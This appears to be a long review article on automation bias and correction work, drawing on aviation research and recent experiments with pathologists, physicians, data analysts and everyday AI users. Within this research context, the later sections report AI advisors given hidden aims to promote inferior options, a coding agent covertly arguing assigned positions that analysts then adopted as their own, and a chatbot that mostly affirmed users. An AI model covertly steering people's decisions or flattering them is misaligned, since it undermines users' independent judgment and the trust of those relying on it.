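# Automation bias and the hidden work of correcting AI output

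## What automation bias and correction work are

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. Correction work is all the time people spend checking, editing, repairing or redoing an AI system's output. Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s, at first mostly in aviation, but both automation bias and correction work also occur in ordinary office work.

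Suppose an office assistant asks a language model, an AI system that produces text in reply to a written request, to draft a two-page briefing, and the draft gives last year's budget where this year's should be. The assistant may find that it reads well and send it on, and a manager then takes the wrong number into a meeting. Or the assistant may look up the figures, correct the error and reread the paragraph that depended on it. This takes perhaps half an hour, which timesheets have no line for, and most of that time would have been needed for checking even if every figure had been right. Either way, the assistant has to decide whether to check without knowing if there is an error to find.

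In *Catching AI's Mistakes Is a Mental Burden* (2026), the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh describes an executive assistant who said she had caught enough problems in AI-drafted itineraries and briefings to build checking time into her routine.

### The terms and their origin in aviation

Airlines and regulators automated cockpits largely to reduce human error. In the 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, studied whether automated aids also created new errors, a problem they called automation bias. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the work, Skitka separates two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice from the aid, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts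 it.

One of her experiments shows how the two differ in practice. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The group with the aid still scored better over all 100 events.

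In the briefing, passing on the wrong budget figure is an error of commission. It would be an error of omission if the draft left out a cut that the government announced in March and the assistant failed to notice because the page looked complete.

Complacency, a related term, means watching an automated system less closely than one should because it usually works, whereas automation bias shows in what a person then decides. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that the two overlap and result from the same processes, in which attention is central, and that both experts and beginners show automation bias.

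People also sometimes rely too little on automation. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance "misuse" and neglect "disuse", and they traced disuse largely to false alarms. When faults are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than real ones. If a fault occurs on one flight in a thousand, and an alarm goes off wrongly on one flight in a hundred, crews hear about ten false alarms for every real one. Ignoring the alarm then becomes a sensible habit, but it is dangerous when the fault is real. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, "abuse", for designers and managers automating a function without regard for how this affects the people who still work with it.

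Rejecting correct automated advice is now usually called algorithm aversion. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) credits the term to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. Recent work on AI, including the 2025 paper, tends to use "overreliance" for what the aviation literature called "misuse".

Appropriate reliance avoids both failures by accepting automated output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) makes this the goal of design and gives an example of each failure. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours and run aground, while paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. The paper also distinguishes trust, which is an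 attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Skitka's students support this distinction. They trusted the aid too little, estimating that it was right about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent, but they still followed its wrong instructions in roughly two out of three cases.

Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific. A person may trust a whole system or only some of its functions. An assistant who trusts the system's prose but not its numbers would skim the text of the briefing and check the numbers.

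### Why monitoring suits people badly

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the underlying difficulty a decade before automation bias had a name. Writing about process plants and flight decks, she observed that a designer who thinks of the human operator as unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator then mostly watches the automation and takes over when it fails.

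Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments which found that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention on a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

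Bainbridge's more serious irony concerns judgement. The plant has a computer because it controls the process better than the operator did, yet the operator must now check that it is working properly, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The computer processes more variables, more quickly, than anyone can follow in real time, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to run the process, it is hard to see why it would be good enough to check the computer's decisions.

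Manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who steps in during an emergency doesn't have that knowledge. The problem gets worse over time, because without regular practice people also lose the skill to run the plant themselves. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

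The half-hour limit does not carry over well to AI drafts, because it applies to displays on which almost nothing happens, and a person reading a briefing has plenty to look at. The problem of the missing picture carries over much better. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed early studies of people using AI to write code and text, and found that work had shifted from producing output to evaluating it. One programmer in those studies said that errors in generated code were hard to see because people understand code less well when they haven't written it.

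### Responsibility without authority

The person who checks the output usually also answers for the result, so attention is only part of the problem. In *Cognitive Technologies*, David Woods (1985) considered a hypothetical computer consultant of the kind AI developers were then building. The user opens a session, and the program prompts the user for data and offers a solution. The user may request a justification before accepting or overriding the solution. The user's role is to supply data and filter out bad solutions.

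Woods doubted that users with formal authority to overrule a program had that authority in practice, since they could only accept or reject its solution and were responsible either way. He called this a responsibility/authority double-bind and saw two ways people would try to escape it. Some would reject everything, finding or inventing grounds to call the machine unreliable. Others would stop deciding, because the consequences of wrongly overruling the machine would be too serious for them. The machine's output would then determine the decision, while the user remained formally responsible for it. Woods noted that referring a problem to a human specialist is different because the specialist generally takes on both the authority and the responsibility.

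Woods also asked how well people can tell good machine solutions from bad ones, and admitted that very little was known. He suggested borrowing two quantities from signal detection theory, the mathematics of picking out a signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell correct output from incorrect output, and the response criterion is how much evidence they want before accepting it. If telling people to be sceptical only makes their criterion stricter, they will catch more errors but also reject more good output, which reduces automation bias but increases algorithm aversion. Reducing both takes greater sensitivity, which has to come from expertise, better information or time spent checking.

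One way to check is to solve the problem independently and compare the answers, which may work but repeats the labour the machine was meant to save. Woods quotes an account of integrated-circuit designers whose layout program did the whole job except for five wires. The engineer who had to connect those five did not know why the program had placed anything where it had, and so had to rethink the whole problem.

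### Correction work and the verification burden

That engineer was doing correction work, and the example shows why the size of an error does not reliably predict how much work it causes. Bainbridge mentions an even earlier instance, a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

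The verification burden is the time and mental effort that go into checking whether the output is right, and it is one part of correction work. In the briefing, it includes looking up a dozen figures. Replacing a wrong figure is repair, which takes seconds. If the assistant would have needed an hour to write the briefing unaided and the model drafts it in one minute, the gross time saved is 59 minutes. After half an hour of checking and repair, the net time saved is 29 minutes.

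The net time saved has to account for everyone's time. If the manager had discovered the wrong figure, the assistant's own tally would still have shown a saving of 59 minutes. *AI Debt*, a preprint of May 2026, argues that when users do not verify AI output properly, the burden often falls on the people who receive it, including judges, teachers, managers and colleagues. Output that looks finished but leaves its recipient to supply the substance is called workslop. Labour that a result depends on but nobody records, credits or pays for is called invisible work.

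Feigh argues that checking a text is a different task from writing it, and not a simpler one. People who create something generally know when it is done, or at least good enough, but people who verify have no such stopping point. They are looking for errors that may not exist, and they cannot predict where an error will be or what it will look like. Finding one does not end the job, since the correction needs checking too. Writing also produces visible progress, while an hour of verification may establish only that nothing was wrong.

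Feigh supports the contrast with research on memory, including a meta-analysis of 86 studies that found people remember what they produced much better than what they only read. This evidence is about recall rather than catching errors, so it supports her argument only indirectly, though it fits what the programmers said about code they had not written. Feigh claims that the speed of a first draft is an incomplete measure of productivity, which the arithmetic of the briefing is enough to establish. She does not claim that there is a universal verification "tax".

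### What changed with language models

The older definitions were developed around systems that gave one answer at a time, such as an alarm that sounded or stayed silent, or a program that named a diagnosis. Experimenters could therefore score reliance simply, by asking for a person's own answer, showing the machine's advice and asking again. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the two usual measures. "Switch fraction" is how often people change their answer to match the advice. "Weight of advice" is how far they move towards it. For example, someone who first estimates 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

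Neither measure works well for a two-page briefing or a block of code. A language model user may keep one sentence and drop the next, or accept the general direction but doubt a particular claim, and may do so over many rounds of prompting. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a user who agrees with a model's argument for an option and then chooses the other one, which leaves it unclear whether the user relied on the model. In *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, Hossain and Nawmi (2026) argue that essay writing has no discrete recommendation to accept or reject and no signal of correctness to score the choice against. They propose classifying reliance by behavior, for instance by distinguishing students who plan their use of the tool and evaluate its output from students who hand over the whole job, including the ideas.

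That argument is persuasive for essays but less so for briefings. A budget figure has a right value and a program can fail a test, so for claims like these an error of commission means what it meant in the cockpit. The older account was not entirely clear-cut either, since Lee and See acknowledged in 2004 that reliance is often a matter of degree. The larger change is that readers have no equivalent of the alarm that alerts an operator to a decision. A page of fluent prose may contain thirty claims with no sign of which one needs attention, and good and bad work arrive, as Feigh puts it, "in the same confident voice". Instead of deciding once whether to check, the reader has to decide for each claim, and makes most of those decisions without noticing.

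AI text may influence even careful readers without their noticing. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) examines how much the wording, structure and sentiment of an AI suggestion appear in the writing of people who saw it but did not copy it. Someone who distrusts an AI draft of a briefing, closes it and writes their own from scratch may still keep its order of topics or its budget figure.

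## How often people accept wrong AI output

To measure how often people accept wrong AI output, experimenters show them advice, knowing whether it is right or wrong, and record what they do with it. People can follow or reject either kind of advice, so there are four possible outcomes, which *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) names as follows.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
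|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct reject |

Errors of commission fall under automation bias. The table leaves out errors of omission because a person has nothing to follow or reject when the system produces no output.

### Why a study needs both rows

Suppose an AI system fills in 100 budget figures, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. One reviewer accepts all 80 right figures and 10 of the wrong ones. A more suspicious reviewer accepts half as many of each, 40 right and 5 wrong, and so has to look up 40 right figures unnecessarily. An experiment that tested only wrong figures would not show this. It would put the acceptance rates at 50 percent and 25 percent, making the second reviewer look twice as careful. In the terms that Woods borrowed from signal detection theory, the second reviewer has a stricter criterion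 but no greater sensitivity.

Rejecting correct advice can also do serious harm. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Some experiments test only correct advice or only incorrect advice, often for a good reason. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) uses only correct advice because it studies how people respond to a system that sometimes declines to advise. This design can show how often people reject good advice, but not how often they accept bad advice, so a high acceptance rate here means that people performed well.

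The full table doesn't separate people whom the advice misled from people who would have made the same mistake without it. A doctor who would have missed a diagnosis anyway still counts as a case of automation bias if they agree with an AI answer that makes the same mistake. To tell the two groups apart, experimenters have to record an answer before they show the advice. A negative consultation is a case in which wrong advice overturns a correct first judgment. The negative consultation rate is how often this happens, but researchers differ on whether to count it per wrong suggestion or per suggestion of any kind, and the choice makes a large difference to the result.

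### Pathologists and physicians

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured negative consultations among 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of stained tissue, which pathologists normally do by eye because counting takes too long. Each expert judged 20 images alone, and judged them again two weeks later with predictions from a working AI system. The predictions were accurate for about half of the images and substantially wrong for the others. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires.

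The AI made the experts more accurate on average. In about 7 percent of the AI-assisted estimates, however, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong estimate after seeing the AI's wrong one. That is around 39 of the 560 estimates (28 experts and 20 images). Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6 to 11 percent.

The 7 percent is a share of all the AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among wrong predictions must be higher. However, some experts might have crossed the 25 percent line on a second look even without AI, and the scoring counts them as misled whenever the AI was also wrong. Estimates of tumour cells are known to vary a good deal from one pathologist to another, and no group repeated the task without AI.

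A second analysis in the same paper models each final estimate as a weighted average of the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction, without using the 25 percent cutoff. The two carried nearly equal weight. The experts worked under time pressure for half of the images, and they relied more on the AI for those. Negative consultations were no more frequent under time pressure, but the wrong estimates were further from the truth.

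A language model gives a doctor a diagnosis with supporting arguments instead of a single number. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians and planted errors in three of the six for the other half.

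Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 percent, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, about 70 percent of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT.

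Those averages probably understate the effect of a planted error, because both groups received sound advice on three of the six cases. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap in correct leading diagnoses on the other three was about 29 points, twice the gap over all six.

Automation bias, which is how Qazi and colleagues interpret the gap, may not explain all of it. Both groups used AI, so physicians who saw a planted error were exposed to a wrong diagnosis and also missed out on the right one, which the other group could read off the screen. Some physicians in the planted-error group may have failed on a hard case because they had no help with it. A third group without AI, or an answer from each physician before they saw the AI output, would have separated these two effects. The trial also can't show whether the 20-hour course helped, because everyone took it, though it does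 show that the course did not make physicians immune to AI errors.

### When people would otherwise say "I don't know"

People who don't know an answer can decline to give one, but neither the two-by-two table nor the negative consultation rate accounts for this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this behaviour with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animated film, and could always decline to answer. Some could get an answer from a language model. The experimenters chose details that rarely appear in online text, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of the answers wrong.

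The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer. For experiments 2 to 4, it covers only participants who had no money at stake.

| Experiment | How the AI advice arrived | Participants | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Live, on request | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | Pre-recorded, on request | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | As in 1b, with confidence ratings | 812 | 17% | 1% |
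| 3 | As in 1b, without confidence ratings | 843 | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | Shown automatically | 853 | 35% | 1% |

The other participants in experiments 2 to 4 gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, and the gap among them was about as wide.

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. In the three experiments where the researchers scored correctness, accuracy among participants with no money at stake was 27.5 percent without AI and 9.2 percent with it. The number of right answers would have stayed the same if the AI had only filled in blanks with wrong answers. It fell by two thirds, so some people must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. This fits the pattern of a negative consultation, although the evidence comes from comparing groups, not from watching individuals change their minds. In experiment 2, average confidence on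 a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that none of this can be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. That seems too strong. Participants had little reason to suspect that the experimenters had picked questions the model would get wrong, and someone who had found chatbots reliable about films might reasonably accept the answer, particularly when a mistake had no penalty. The rise in confidence is harder to defend, since a one-line answer about a turtle is weak evidence. The accuracy figures are also a poor guide to current chatbots. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the rest.

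Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for a closely related pattern. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether the AI was accurate, and people who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident. Neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated the effect. Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people held back from answering, so the evidence that people stopped saying "I don't know" comes from the film experiments.

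### Decisions with no wrong answer

Many decisions at work have no single correct answer. The assistant with the briefing might compare this year's budget with last year's or with a five-year average, and could defend either choice. Experts increasingly give such work to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and running the code for an analysis. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

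Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom*, a randomized trial that Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, published in October 2026. They recruited 50 analysts who specialise in causal inference, which means using statistics to work out what causes what. Each analyst spent about an hour with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, estimating how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then had to recommend expanding the programme or ending it.

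*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices of method that the analysts made before reaching their recommendation. They could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare the farms' results directly, with adjustments, or compare how the results changed over time. They could assess all the member farms or only those enrolled in the programme, and they could weight every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for its side and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

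On the four choices of method, the analysts sided with the agent 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the agent had no influence. Many of them probably had no opinion before seeing the agent's choice. But KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60 percent of the cases where the agent disagreed.

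The agent's assigned side on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The agent seems to have influenced the recommendation through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations from the four coin flips on method alone, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time.

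Afterwards the analysts explained their choices in writing. Of the 50, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Most of them still recalled their decisions accurately.

The 86 percent measures deference, not error. Both options were defensible every time, so following the agent could not make an analyst wrong, and the figure is not comparable to the 7 percent from pathology. An analyst with no view on how to weight farms loses little by taking a competent suggestion. The agent was also useful. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, reports serious flaws in method or code in 55 percent of analyses done without AI and 6 percent of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it.

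Deference matters here because a manager who reads the recommendation will take it for the analyst's independent judgment. If three analysts reach the same conclusion, they seem to confirm one another, but they may all have used the same agent. Agents favor some options even when they aren't told to. In a check that KIberblick reports, an agent with no assigned side picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs.

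The trial has limits that its authors acknowledge. The agent had instructions to take a side, the trial used a single task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

In an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 people rated four options in an everyday decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to deal with criticism at work, before and after consulting an AI advisor. Each scenario was designed so that one option was best, but some of the advisors had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior one. These advisors moved preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage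 points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones, yet over three quarters of the people who used them called them helpful. People can therefore be led to a worse choice in much the same way as the analysts were led to a neutral one, although these advisors were meant to mislead and the coding agent was not.

### Evidence that people resist AI advice

Kahn and colleagues found much less over-trust. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had also been to university. Participants saw each picture of an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and judged from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

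In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to the wrong one had started with the right one, which makes each of these cases a negative consultation. Kahn and colleagues report rejection rates for correct advice of 44.4 percent among cadets and 45.1 percent among the public, and conclude that people were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice.

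That conclusion is uncertain because the paper's totals do not fit its description of them. The paper says these figures cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But with 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44 percent of rounds, there should be about 520 trials with AI advice of any kind, and the paper counts 516. It therefore seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. If so, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as rejecting right advice. This must have happened often, since the cadets had got 77 percent of the practice rounds right. The true rate at which people refused a correction they needed could be much lower or much higher than 44 percent, and it cannot be calculated from the published totals.

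The finding on wrong advice is more robust. Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong AI advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, including practice scores and knowledge of AI. The predicted rate of following the advice was then 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Cadets also switched more often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent of trials) than when testing was still under way (4.6 percent), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. West Point's training may be the reason, but cadets differ from other young people in many ways, and the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

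A trial of advice about charity is also evidence against a general tendency to do what AI suggests. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Before answering, some participants discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person, while others received no advice. The trial included 572 people, counting the human advisors.

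Participants rated the AI as clearly more trustworthy, more rational and more convincing than the human advisors. Yet the average amount they gave did not differ significantly between those who talked to the AI (£25.8), those who talked to a person (£28.3) and those who got no advice (£30.4). The evidence that advice made no difference is modest, since the data were between 2.4 and 5.9 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, depending on which two groups are compared.

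The AI in the donation trial barely tried to sway participants, so the result doesn't show that people resist an AI that does. It affirmed what the participant was doing in 87 percent of conversations, against 47 percent for human advisors, and both almost never challenged participants outright. When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation it accommodated the user, and the amounts it suggested averaged £36.7, almost the same as the £35.9 that human advisors suggested. Claude Code in Anthropic's trial had a position to argue for, which may explain much of the difference between the two results. The donation trial supports Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance, since trust in the AI was much higher than trust in people but behaviour was no different.

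### Why the rates differ so much

The rates vary partly because they use different denominators. In the aircraft experiment, members of the public followed wrong advice in 9 percent of all the easier trials with AI advice, which amounts to 18 percent of the easier trials in which that advice was wrong. The 7 percent from pathology is also a share of the total, not just of the cases with wrong advice.

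The AI's error rate also matters, and experimenters choose it. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the cases for one group, and the AI got almost all of the film questions wrong. An office worker in 2026 encounters errors far less often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Experiments with many errors may therefore understate the share of wrong answers that people accept in ordinary use, but overstate the total number. For example, if an AI is wrong half the time and people accept 30 percent of its errors, they accept 15 wrong answers per 100. If it is wrong one time in 20 and they accept 60 percent of its errors, they accept 3 per 100.

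Tasks also differ in how easy it is to check the advice. In the easier aircraft rounds, the picture showed the wings and tail, and participants could compare them with a guide. A person who has forgotten a film can check the AI's answer only by looking it up. An analyst choosing between two defensible statistical methods has no right answer to check the agent's suggestion against. Across these experiments, acceptance was higher where the advice was harder to check, but the experiments differ in so many other ways that this is suggestive at best.

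Asking people for their own answer before they see advice may change what they do. The cadets in the aircraft experiment had committed to an answer seconds before they saw the advice, and the screen reminded them of that answer. KIberblick reports that in 77 percent of the decisions in Anthropic's trial, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one. Most office work is closer to the analysts' situation than the cadets', because people usually ask for a draft before they have written anything. The study designs that measure negative consultations most cleanly may therefore underestimate the rates in ordinary use.

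The evidence on expertise is mixed. In the pathology experiment, people with more years in the field relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Ma, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals think aloud while doing a data-science hiring test with an AI agent (*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*). Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to scrutinise the agent's work. The study describes how experts work, but its sample is too small to estimate how much expertise helps.

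In Anthropic's trial, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to IT之家. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. The essay also describes an experiment without AI in which estate agents and students valued houses after seeing manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed the agents as much as the students, but the students admitted it and the agents mostly denied it. The analysts who left Claude Code out of their explanations may have been doing something similar, and if so, the omission is not specific to AI.

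Expertise probably protects people from accepting wrong AI output when it lets them see the error. If so, it would help a pathologist examining a tissue sample more than an analyst choosing between two sound methods.

Stakes are the hardest factor to judge from these experiments. People who stood to lose ten cents on a film question asked for AI advice a little less often, but that is a small loss. The physicians in Pakistan diagnosed fictitious patients, and the cadets identified aircraft for a small amount of course credit. People might check more carefully when a patient or a passenger plane depends on the answer, though the crew of the Vincennes were under that kind of pressure and made the opposite error, disregarding correct computer output.

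## Why people stop checking

Someone who passes on a wrong figure may have checked it and missed the error, or may never have checked it. For a good deal of AI output, a check takes more time than it saves, though skipping it looks careless once an error comes to light.

### When a check is worth the time

Let p be the chance that the output contains an error, d the chance that a check finds it, L the time lost if it slips through, F the time to fix it and c the time to check. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the reader always spends c, spends F as well if the check finds an error, and still loses L if it misses one. Subtracting one total from the other shows that checking pays when

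p × d × (L − F) > c

Suppose the assistant from the earlier example can check a short briefing in 5 minutes and would catch an error 80 percent of the time. Fixing an error takes 10 minutes, and one that reaches the meeting wastes an hour, so catching an error saves 50 minutes. If one briefing in five contains an error, checking saves 0.2 × 0.8 × 50 = 8 minutes on average and takes 5, so the assistant should check. If only one in twenty does, checking saves 2 minutes and takes 5, so the assistant should skip it. The break-even point is one briefing in eight, but it is much lower when errors waste more time. If an error would waste an eight-hour day, checking would save time on average even if only one briefing in 75 were wrong.

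More errors can therefore get through when the model is better. If one briefing in five contains an error, the assistant checks all 100 briefings and misses 4 of the 20 errors. If only one in twenty does, the assistant stops checking and all 5 errors get through. Stopping is still the right decision on these figures, because the average time lost per briefing, including time spent checking, falls from 9 minutes to 3.

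These sums count everyone's time, but the assistant has little reason to count anyone else's. If 45 of the 60 lost minutes fall on the manager and 15 on the assistant, then at one error in five, a check saves the assistant an average of 0.2 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.8 minutes but takes 5 minutes. Skipping it therefore saves the assistant 4.2 minutes on average, while the manager loses 7.2. Even if every briefing contained an error, a 5-minute check would save the assistant only 4 minutes.

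### Experiments that change the cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits in roughly this way. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that picked one of four exits and whose accuracy was usually 80 percent. The researchers varied the effort of checking by changing the size of the maze, from 10-by-10 to 50-by-50, and what the AI showed along with its answer.

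When people saw only the AI's answer, they accepted more wrong exits in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the AI's path to the exit reduced this over-reliance in the largest mazes, where finding a route unaided takes longest and people could spot a mistake by seeing the path cross a wall. Highlighting made no clear difference in the smaller mazes. Written directions ("left, up, right") worked no better than no explanation, since people had to trace each step through the maze. In one version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw that version.

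People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct maze paid more. The fourth study paid 114 people 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. In the last study, people could give up some of their pay to get an explanation with the answer, and they gave up more for a highlighted path than for written directions. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is a strategic choice, not an inevitable feature of human thinking.

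That conclusion has some weaknesses. A highlighted path through a maze fully proves whether the exit is right, but explanations of AI output rarely provide such proof. The participants were online workers with little at stake, and some enjoyed the mazes. The account can also be adjusted to fit results it didn't predict. The researchers had expected highlighting to help in medium-sized mazes, and when it didn't, they suggested that those mazes were not hard enough. To make firm predictions, the theory needs an independent measure of effort, which the last study began to provide by measuring how much pay people gave up.

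In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) instead made correcting errors more work. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The workers saw each figure presented as "according to the AI" and had to say whether it was correct, but the researchers had prepared the figures and planted the errors themselves. Half of the workers only had to mark errors, while the others also had to enter the right figure, which raises F in the rule above.

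Participants who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections and missed more errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was similar, at 68 percent compared with 66 percent for the others, and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. The extra work made people less willing to call a figure wrong (their criterion, in signal detection terms) but did not change how well they could tell correct figures from wrong ones (their sensitivity).

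Participants missed many errors even when they checked. They caught 82 percent of mistyped numbers and about 77 percent of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. They spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), and as long on the figures they misjudged as on those they judged correctly. Because d is low for errors that require knowledge of the rules, telling people to check more would take time and find few of them.

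### A rational worker who stops checking

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, worked out mathematically how a worker with no biases would decide how much to hand over to an AI system and how hard to check the results. More checking finds more errors, with diminishing returns, and the worker redoes by hand any task where a check finds one. The worker weighs the chance of success against the effort. The employer weighs the two in a similar way, but typically has more to gain and lose from the result and bears only part of the worker's effort.

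For any given level of checking, each additional task the worker delegates changes their payoff by the same amount. If that amount is positive, the worker does best to delegate everything, and if it is negative, to delegate nothing. A tiny difference in ability can change the amount from slightly negative to slightly positive, which switches the worker from delegating nothing to delegating everything. The worker ends up doing everything by hand, delegating everything and checking it, or delegating everything unchecked.

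In the paper's illustrative example, the AI succeeds at 65 percent of tasks and the worker at 75 percent. A success is worth 14 units more than a failure to the worker and 26 units more to the employer. Suppose doing a task by hand takes the worker 1 unit of effort. If the worker's checking skill is just below a certain threshold, the worker's best choice is to do every task by hand. With slightly more skill, it is to delegate every task and check the results, which catches about 35 percent of the AI's errors. The success rate then falls from 75 percent to about 74 percent, so the employer is slightly worse off with the better checker. Checking has to improve well beyond the threshold before the employer gains from the AI.

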